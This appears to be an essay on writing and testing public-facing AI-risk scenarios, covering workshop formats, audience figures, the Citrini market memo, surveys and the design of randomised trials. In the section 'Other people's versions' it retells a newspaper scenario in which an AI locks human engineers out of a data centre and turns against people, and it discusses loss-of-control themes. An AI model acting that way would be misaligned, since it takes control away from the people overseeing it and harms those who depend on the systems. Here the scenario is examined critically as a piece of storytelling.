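One pair based their scenario on a technical paper about watermarks, which are hidden patterns that let a computer recognise text written by AI. They imagined a world in which everyone writes with watermarked AI. Their character, an analyst called Sam, finds a document that has no watermark because somebody wrote it without AI.

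Levent admits that an afternoon is not nearly enough time for a substantial piece of writing, and calls the scenes seeds for later stories. Kanishk Gandhi, one of the researchers, said the exercise still helped him imagine the promising and worrying possibilities of his work if taken to its limit.

| | AI Impacts | Scenario forecasting | Stories for the Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Two days online, about six hours each | Three sessions | A day and a half, including three and a half hours for the scenes |
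| Groups | Open to anyone, on either day or both | Threes | Pairs of one film-maker and one researcher |
| Prompt | Write a plausible history of the future | Describe five stages leading to superintelligence | Turn a research paper into a scene |
| Criticism | Objections to implausible events | Probability questions | A partner's reactions during the writing |
| Output | Revised vignettes | Five-stage forecasts, six of which the writers agreed to share | Short scenes, four of them published |

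The Stanford exercises are the best starting point for a public-facing scenario, because each pair has a named person with a problem before they write anything. But that format had no step for criticizing the plot, which the AI Impacts participants did for much of both days. A workshop on scenarios for the public needs both the named person and the criticism. It can leave out the probability questions, which are most useful to people who already have forecasts to compare.

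### Stories as prompts

When a facilitator asks how AI could do harm, most participants may name the same few dangers. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether short stories would help people think of a wider range of harms.

They used AI to write stories of about five sentences. In one, a system classifies a construction worker as being at high risk of diabetes because he takes few steps each day. He explains that his job is hard physical labour, but his doctor trusts the system and orders unnecessary tests.

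The researchers randomly assigned 45 people to three groups of 15. Everyone attended a tutorial of about 15 minutes and later described at least two ways an AI system could help people and two ways it could harm them. One group read no story. Another first read two stories about the same system, one with a good outcome and one with a bad outcome. The third group explored such a pair of stories in a 15-minute discussion with experts simulated by AI. The researchers then sorted the harms into 17 kinds.

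| | No story | Stories only | Stories and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms described | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Kinds of harm | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Share in the three commonest kinds | 79% | 61% | 43% |
| Entropy | 2.33 | 2.93 | 3.70 |

In Zhao and colleagues' detailed results, privacy and well-being made up about 55% of the answers from people who read no story. They give the share as 79.1% in their abstract, but that figure also includes a third kind of harm, the loss of a service or its benefits.

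Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread across kinds of harm. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers that name each kind. If everyone names the same kind, H is zero. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally common kinds that would have the same entropy. That number is about 5 for people who read no story, 7.6 for those who only read stories and 13 for those who also had the discussion.

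All three groups described a similar number of harms, so people who read stories didn't get their wider range just by writing more. But the discussion group had more time, and its members could ask for hints and "what if" questions about possible risks, so the gap between 10 and 17 kinds of harm may come from the prompting. The comparison between the no-story and stories-only groups is fairer, although the tutorial for readers had five extra slides on using stories to think about harms.

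The numbers are also uncertain. Seven kinds of harm appeared only in the discussion group, and three of those come from a single answer each. Two people sorted the answers and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement), so a different judgement about one answer could remove one of these kinds. The paper reports very strong statistical significance, but its t-values are in the hundreds, which are very unlikely with 45 people. The calculation probably counted thousands of computer-generated resamples as extra participants.

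Most participants had technical backgrounds, and all had some earlier interest or coursework in AI ethics. People without that background might gain more from a story, or might repeat the harm they had just read about. The study is still a reasonable basis for opening a workshop with two short stories, since this takes a few minutes and costs almost nothing. The facilitator should ask people for their own ideas before they read the stories, and should choose stories about different kinds of harm.

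### What goes wrong

Workshops often produce plot outlines. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) describes an exercise in which participants had about 15 minutes to write a story on a card before reading it aloud. With so little time, most people will write what happens without deciding who it happens to.

A short vignette that a reader posted as a comment under Kokotajlo's *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (2021) is a good example of an outline, because nobody in it has a name or wants anything. AI makes persuasive ideologies easy to produce, and universities fill with ideologues. One sentence reads, in full, "There are some wars." The idea is interesting, though, and it was only a quick forum comment.

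An editor can tell that a draft is an outline if it never shows one person doing something on a particular day. The editor can then choose the most promising sentence and ask its author to turn it into a scene. For example, a sentence about the takeover of the universities could become a scene in which a laboratory technician's supervisor tells her to throw away a result.

Organisers can also move some of the writing outside the workshop. *Scenarios*, a UK government worksheet for facilitators, has organisers write up the narratives afterwards. Digital Futures Lab's *A call for stories* (2026) invited people in India aged 18 to 29 to pitch stories about the future of work, based on what they had seen or experienced. Twenty-five of them were to develop their stories with editorial help before a two-day workshop in October. Writing before the workshop is probably better, because the writers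 arrive with characters they have already thought about.

Experts also tend to write for each other. A simplified version of the scenario forecasting workshop gave people 75 minutes to write and told them that the goal was not to entertain. Its suggested questions were about who builds the first human-level AI, whether anyone steals it and how it affects geopolitics. Only the last was about what happens to humanity. These questions make sense for forecasters, but the answers will be general narratives full of terms that outsiders don't know.

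To check whether a draft assumes specialist knowledge, an editor can ask someone who wasn't at the workshop to read it and retell it. The reader usually hesitates where the writer has assumed such knowledge. The best repair is to let a lay person write while the specialist answers questions. At Stanford, professional screenwriters wrote down the scenes, but no member of the general public took part.

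Mixed groups also have drawbacks. Avin warns that teaching non-experts takes significant effort, and that gaps in what people know can slow or derail a conversation. Kieslich and colleagues dealt with this by giving everyone the same short introduction to what generative AI can do, where it fails and how it is developing. Sending out a page like this in advance would save much of a workshop's first hour.

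Organisers can also decide the conclusion in advance. Kieslich and colleagues asked for negative effects, the 15-minute exercise required an optimistic story, and the Stanford scenes could not be about AI as a threat. Levent reports a concern that this last rule would turn the stories into propaganda for AI. The rule still allowed conflict, and in one scene a frustrating chatbot stands in the way of justice, but no pair could write about losing control of AI even if they considered it the most likely outcome.

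Organisers can reasonably ask for a particular kind of story, such as a cyberattack scenario for a campaign, but they shouldn't present the results as what people expect or fear. If an editor could have guessed every ending from the instructions, the stories show what the instructions asked for, not what participants believe. To find out what participants think, the organiser should ask an open question before announcing the theme, and keep the answers. Anyone who publishes the stories should print the instructions with them.

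A confident speaker can have the same effect as a leading prompt. Avin lists groupthink among the risks of bringing experts together, and Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues note in *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) that people participate unequally in workshops. An editor should be suspicious if several stories have the same cause or use the same unusual phrase. Having people write silently before they talk prevents much of this.

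### A one-day plan for a mixed group

This proposed plan combines parts of the formats above, and nobody has tested the combination. It is for 12 people in four groups of three, each with one AI specialist and two lay people with different jobs. A week before the workshop, everyone receives a one-page introduction to AI, and the lay participants write half a page about a recent day when a computer system made their work easier or harder.

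| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The organiser explains what the stories are for, who might publish them, and that writers can refuse. |
| 10:20 | Everyone silently lists ways in which AI could help or harm somebody they know. The organiser collects copies. |
| 10:40 | Everyone reads two very short stories, one with a good outcome and one with a bad outcome, and adds to their list. |
| 11:00 | In groups, the lay people describe their working days. The specialist explains one thing that AI systems can already do. Together they draw a futures wheel. |
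| 11:30 | Break |
| 11:45 | Each group chooses a harm, agrees on about five events that lead to it, and names a person whom it affects. |
| 12:10 | Each lay person writes one scene of 300 to 500 words. The specialist writes half a page on why the events could happen, and answers questions. |
| 12:55 | Lunch |
| 13:45 | Groups exchange drafts. Specialists mark the event they find least believable. Lay readers mark the first place where they were confused or lost interest. |
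| 14:35 | The writers revise, with their specialist's help. |
| 15:20 | Break |
| 15:30 | The writers read their scenes aloud, and the others say what surprised them. |
| 16:15 | Everyone says whether the organiser may use their work, and under what name. |
| 16:30 | Close |

The plan gives writers 90 minutes in two sittings, because the forecasting participants valued writing more than discussion. Two people in each group write about the same events, so the group can see how much the choice of protagonist changes the story. If a hospital porter and a retired teacher both write about a failure of the ambulance system, the porter may describe the queue at the entrance and the teacher a neighbour's phone call, and the editor can use both.

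If the theme is loss of control over AI, the organiser should announce it at 11:00, after collecting the lists. The specialist then has to make sure that one of the five events lets the protagonist see the cause.

Eight drafts might contain one or two scenarios worth developing. The organiser should reserve an editor's time for the following weeks and pay the chosen writers for further work. The specialist should check the final version again, since edits that improve a scene can easily break the chain of events behind it.

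## Publishing the scenario and measuring what it changed

After the workshop and the editing, someone has to get the scenario to readers. It is much easier to count how many people opened it than to find out whether it changed what they believe or do. Even the team behind the popular video of *AI 2027* doesn't know whether the video changed what its viewers believe or do.

### What the audience figures mean

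Within weeks of publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project had almost a million visitors to its website, and 166,000 people had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Vice President Vance said he had read it. According to the Croatian news site tportal, he also said it seriously worried him. Kokotajlo expects a US president to panic about AI one day, and hopes the ideas in *AI 2040* will already be part of the public debate by then. If he is right, one reader in high office could matter more than all the others. But a worried official might respond in many ways, including by speeding up AI development to beat China, which is how the "race" ending of *AI 2027* begins.

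The 80,000 Hours team published more detailed figures for its video. It spent about $50,000 directly and 450 hours of staff time, for a total of roughly $160,000. The team had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December 2025, the video had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time. It therefore cost about $0.11 per hour watched and less than two cents per view.

The team's next film, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, cost slightly more and drew 2.7 million views, at about 40 cents per hour watched. That is still cheap, but a new project shouldn't budget as if it will match the first film's success.

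The number of views also doesn't show how little of the video people saw. The average viewer watched 29% of it, or about nine and a half minutes. Some presumably watched to the end while many others left almost at once, but no more than about three in ten can have seen the whole video. Most of the audience would therefore miss anything placed in the last minute, such as a request to write to a politician or the caveats that critics found missing.

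The team also doesn't know how much an hour of watching is worth. It estimates between 1/300 and 1/3 of the value of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website, because viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach and probably engage less deeply. Enough viewing to match the value of one hour of reading would therefore cost between $0.34 and $34. The team considers even $34 acceptable compared with its other work.

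The team also wants viewers to act on what they have learned but isn't sure how, which makes the effect harder to measure. Someone who works on animal welfare commented that views are a good measure if the aim is awareness, but that a film meant to make people contact their representatives might need a different request at the end, and content that prepares viewers for it. The effect of Joan's story is easier to measure because its ending suggests one specific action. The publisher can ask local ambulance services how many people have asked who checks their downgraded calls.

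National polls are not sensitive enough to detect the effect of one scenario. The AI Futures Project predicted that even in 2027, only 4% of Americans would tell Gallup that AI was the country's most important problem. It pointed out that climate change had recently scored 1%, although plenty of people worry about it.

### The memo from June 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. The firm's founder, James van Geelen, developed it with the entrepreneur Alap Shah. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of large companies has fallen 38% from its peak.

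AI causes this crisis by working well. Companies replace office staff with AI agents and spend some of the savings on more AI, which lets them dismiss more people. The dismissed workers spend less, so companies that sell to them lose income and cut their own staff. AI agents also start shopping for people and look for ways around delivery apps and card fees. Software companies default on their loans. By June 2028, even borrowers with excellent credit records are struggling to pay mortgages they took out when they had good salaries.

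The memo is a general narrative, and most of its detail comes from real company names and invented news headlines. The only ordinary person in it is a product manager who loses a $180,000 job and ends up earning $45,000 driving for Uber. After a few sentences about her, the memo moves on with the remark, "The point is less the individual story and more the second-order math."

On Monday, the S&P 500 fell by 1%. Vlastelica and Ford report in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade as IBM drops most in 25 years* that DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone, all named in the memo, fell by at least 6%. Uber, Mastercard and Visa fell by 4% or more. One market strategist complained that "a literal work of fiction" had sent the market into a tailspin. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that this may have been the first market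 dip partly caused by self-published fiction.

The memo was one of several possible causes of the fall in stocks. CBA Newsroom's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) also mentions President Trump's announcement that weekend of a temporary 15% tariff, up from the 10% he had announced on Friday after losing a case in the Supreme Court. The investor and author Nassim Taleb warned of bankruptcies among software companies. IBM fell by 13%, its worst day since 2000, but Anthropic had just announced that its AI could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers.

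The losses at the named companies are the best evidence that the memo had some effect. A tariff on imports is unlikely to explain why a food-delivery company's shares fell six times as far as the market. However, Citrini had picked companies that people could easily imagine AI harming, and nervous investors had already been selling such shares for weeks. To estimate the memo's own effect, researchers would have to compare the named companies with similar ones that it left out. They would still need to be cautious, because *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) shows that the usual methods for estimating how news affects share prices can give wrong answers, especially in volatile periods.

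The market as a whole quickly recovered most of the loss. The S&P 500 regained nearly three-quarters of it on Tuesday, helped by a large deal for AI chips, according to CBA Newsroom's *US stocks rise after getting a reminder of AI's potential upsides* (2026).

The memo had this effect even though it had hardly any people in it. Many of its readers owned shares in the companies it named, so they didn't need a character to make DoorDash's collapse feel close, and they could act on their fear within seconds by selling. Most members of the public have neither that personal stake nor such an easy response, so the memo is poor evidence that a general narrative would move them.

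Critics can also check a detailed chain of causes. Four days after publication, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described the trading firm's rebuttal. The firm reported that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that daily use of AI at work was stable. It argued that replacing office workers on the scenario's scale would need far more computing power, whose price would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. It also argued that the profits from AI wouldn't vanish, because their owners would spend or invest them.

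That last point is a serious problem for the memo, which depends on a collapse in spending. It is less reassuring to the product manager, because the owners' spending might never give her another good job. Lichtenberg also describes the "Engels' pause", a period around 1800 when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. Critics would have had much less to examine if Citrini had told only the product manager's story.

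The preface calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction". Vlastelica and Ford quoted that phrase, but Desmarais repeatedly called the memo a prediction in *AI doomsday?*, a summary for Euronews. A publisher can't prevent this, but can make it less likely by giving reporters a two-sentence summary that includes the label.

### Other people's versions

In November 2026, the *Daily Mail* published a minute-by-minute scenario of an AI apocalypse. The reporter, Guy Adams, had interviewed experts and asked several AI systems how events might unfold. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa retold it at length. In the scenario, an AI system that runs an American data centre is repairing a fault and locks out the human engineers because they might slow it down. Identical systems around the world do the same. Banks and hospitals lose access to their records, and the head of MI5 gets a phone call in the night.

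The opening is believable because of real computer failures, including one that had disrupted email for hundreds of millions of people that same month. The first casualty is a young woman in a New York hospital, whose doctors miss her sepsis because they can't see her blood results. She would have made a good protagonist, but she has no name, and the story leaves her almost immediately.

The explanation of the AI's behaviour is weaker. Blocking the engineers uses up computing power, so the machines start treating humans as an enemy. As with Agent 002, readers could conclude that only a hostile AI is dangerous. The article mentions Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips without any hostility, but readers are more likely to remember the hostile machines. Newsbomb's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, from Greece, and a Romanian version, *Cum ar putea Apocalipsa AI să distrugă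 omenirea?*, both open with the lights going out, money disappearing and nuclear weapons launching. A writer whose scenario might be republished this way should put the cause in the opening lines, because other outlets copy those.

Some campaigners prefer to train the people who retell the story. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a bootcamp in Berkeley in July 2026, partly funded by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. Nearly 60 online creators lived there rent-free on condition that they posted a video every day. They didn't have to mention AI. The organisers hoped that some would build loyal audiences and take up the subject because they had come to care about it.

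One creator's video correcting false claims about how much water data centres use drew more than 6 million views and 800,000 likes. A well-known essay on the same subject had 452 likes. These counts overstate the difference in reach, because TikTok users give likes far more freely than readers of long essays do, but the video still reached more people.

One organiser hoped the bootcamp would get more views per dollar than advertising. That is a poor measure, because it would count the bootcamp's most viewed video, a joke about a woman running to hug her best friend, as a success. Transformer also reports accusations that the organisers were manufacturing a grassroots movement, and several participants more or less accepted the description. Creators can answer part of this criticism by saying who paid for their training.

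### One evening at Harvard

The easiest way to look for a change in opinion is to survey people before and after an event. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

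About 180 people attended. Before and after the event, they could answer anonymous questions on their phones, including one about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if its development went largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, analyses the answers of the 89 people who responded both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

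People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed more:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The apparent reversal among experts comes from two people. The rest of the pattern is plausible, since newcomers heard more that was new to them. It suggests that a scenario will have the most effect on readers who have never thought about the subject. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when someone surprised by the talk might have said they had known little.

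Only about an hour passed between the surveys, so outside news can't explain the change, as it might for the surveys around *The Day After*, which were weeks apart. The Harvard results have other weaknesses, though, and a group that surveys its own readers would face most of them too.

The audience was self-selected, so the results may not apply to people who would never go to such a talk. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were bored or unconvinced. If none of the 40 had changed their minds, the average rise would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

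The audience also knew what the speaker wanted them to believe, and some may have picked a higher number out of politeness. Psychologists call the clues that lead people to do this "demand characteristics". Anonymous answers help, but people can still want to please the researcher.

Finally, the change may not have lasted. Nobody asked the audience again in April, so the survey can't show how much of the change remained a month later.

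### Asking people whether they changed their minds

In Wilson's pilot study, 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI. Wilson then asked how the reading had affected their concern, and 79% said it had increased.

Wilson assigned the texts at random, so the study can compare them. It can't show how much any one text changed people's minds, because everybody read about AI risk and nobody gave an opinion beforehand. The question also makes the expected answer obvious.

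AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports four polls in which about 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would drive humanity to extinction or leave it substantially disempowered, read an argument, and then estimated it again. In the main poll, with 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rise was about 1.3%.

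The gap between 79% and 20% may be partly due to the two studies using different texts, and a person can also become more concerned without changing their probability estimate. But the gap is so wide that the form of the question probably explains a good part of it. Anyone measuring the effect of a scenario should ask people what they think and determine from the answers whether their views changed.

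AI Impacts also included a dummy argument. It had the same introduction as the others, which presented it as a reason why AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. It was among the three worst at raising estimates, but overall its results looked much like those of the real arguments. Without the dummy, the pollsters might have taken all of the small average rise as evidence that their arguments worked.

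People also changed their estimates more often with a slider than with buttons or a text box, perhaps because they couldn't set the slider to the same spot twice. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. This needn't worry a writer who plans to print objections next to a story, as long as the objections are good, because readers who lower their estimates in response have learned something.

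The argument that experts are worried did worst. A reader of the post suggested this was because the argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, while participants' average estimate beforehand was 24%. The 5% figure may have lowered their estimates. A note telling readers that the birthday lunch has a one in six chance of happening could have the same effect on some of them. The writer should print it anyway, and shouldn't judge the scenario by how far it raises people's estimates. A scenario also works if it persuades someone who believed doom was certain to accept a lower, better-supported figure.

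### How many people a trial needs

A randomised trial deals with most of these problems, because random assignment spreads worried, polite and well-informed people roughly evenly across the groups. People still choose whether to join the trial, so the results may not apply to those who wouldn't.

The groups also have to be large. Even if two stories work equally well, one group will score slightly higher by luck. With *n* people in each group, the typical size of that lucky difference (the standard error) is √(2/*n*) SD. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Those two requirements together mean that the true effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the first requirement and 0.84 for the second. Rearranging gives:

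*n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Here *d* is the true effect in SD.

| Effect to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 63 |
| 0.2 SD | about 390 |
| 0.14 SD | about 800 |
| 0.1 SD | about 1,570 |

Halving the effect you want to detect quadruples the number of people you need. The 0.2 SD row is about right for testing whether a story does better than no story, and 0.14 SD is Oschatz and Marker's estimate of a story's advantage over a non-story message. Ward and Noetel found a difference of only about 0.1 SD between describing one victim and giving statistics.

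By this formula, Wilson's study, with about 25 people per text, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 SD or more. One of the four texts, a story told in general terms about gradually losing control of AI, had the highest average for increased concern, at 1.88 points compared with 1.24 for the lowest. But differences this large among the four texts could easily be due to chance.

Wilson also reports a "medium" effect size of 0.228 (Cohen's *f*) as evidence that the reading changed people's concern. That statistic measures how much the four texts differed, not how much people changed. In a study of this size, four equally effective texts would typically produce a value of about 0.18 by chance, and Wilson reports 0.176 for support for regulation.

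Asking people's opinions in advance lets researchers adjust for where each person started, so a trial needs fewer people, roughly half as many if earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7. But the first question may reveal what the trial is about. Asking it at least a week beforehand, in a longer survey on several subjects, makes the connection less obvious.

An organisation that makes films can afford a good trial. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 online participants, or about $1.57 each for roughly three minutes of reading. At that rate, a trial comparing two stories, with 1,570 readers for each story, would cost about $4,900.

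### Testing the everyday protagonist

Giving half the participants the summary of the ambulance failure and the other half Joan's story would not show whether Joan herself made a difference, because the texts differ in other ways. Her story has scenes, dialogue and details such as a van full of paint tins, and it leaves out how developers trained the system. If it did better, the vivid detail could be the reason, and if it did worse, the missing explanation could be.

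A better trial, which nobody has yet run, would use five texts of equal length. Each participant would read one:

| Text | What comparing it with Joan's story tests |
|---|---|
| Joan's story, in scenes | |
| The same failure, in scenes that follow the engineer who discovers it | Whether it matters that the protagonist is an ordinary person |
| The same failure, in equally detailed scenes, each about a different person | Whether it matters that readers stay with one person |
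| The same failure, as a general narrative | Whether the whole approach beats a summary |
| A story about something else | Whether Joan's story has any effect |

The four ambulance texts must contain the same cause, death toll (3,100), ending and statement of probability. To check this, the researchers could ask a few people who don't know the purpose of the trial to list the facts they learned from each text.

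Joan might also be a better character than the engineer, so the trial should use several stories, as Ward and Noetel did. It could divide the 1,570 people assigned to each version among four subjects, such as the ambulances, the town's water, the data centre permit and the pandemic, so that about 390 people read each story in each version. If the everyday protagonist did better in only one of the four, the difference would probably be due to that particular story.

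That makes 7,850 people, who would cost about $12,300 at Wilson's rate. Longer texts and a follow-up might triple the price to $37,000, less than a quarter of the cost of the 80,000 Hours video. A group that can afford only two versions should keep Joan's story and the one that moves between people, because comparing them isolates the effect of following one person.

Researchers should choose the main question before seeing any answers, since a trial with twenty questions will probably produce a striking result on one of them by chance. For the ambulance texts, the main question could be how strongly people agree that a human dispatcher should approve every downgrade. Researchers should also ask readers what caused the deaths, because Joan's readers may care more but understand less, and a campaign needs to know if that happens.

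Some participants should get the chance to do something real, such as sending a question to their local ambulance service. Few will do it, so the groups need to be even larger. Detecting a rise from 4% to 6% in the share who act takes about 1,860 people per group.

Presenting the trial as research on short fiction and mixing the AI questions with others helps hide its purpose. Participants who have read only one version are unlikely to guess that the trial is about the protagonist. About a month later, the researchers can ask the main question again in a survey that doesn't mention the story, then explain the purpose once everyone has finished. If a third of the participants don't reply, each group needs to start with about 2,360 people to end with 1,570.

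This trial would still pay people to read to the end. To learn what happens outside a laboratory, researchers could show another group only the opening at first, and let them stop reading whenever they like without losing any money. They would then have to compare everyone who received each version, including those who stopped after a line. People who finish a general narrative probably already care about the subject, so comparing only the finishers would reintroduce self-selection. It would also hide what may be the main advantage of Joan's story, that more people keep reading to find out whether the ambulance comes.
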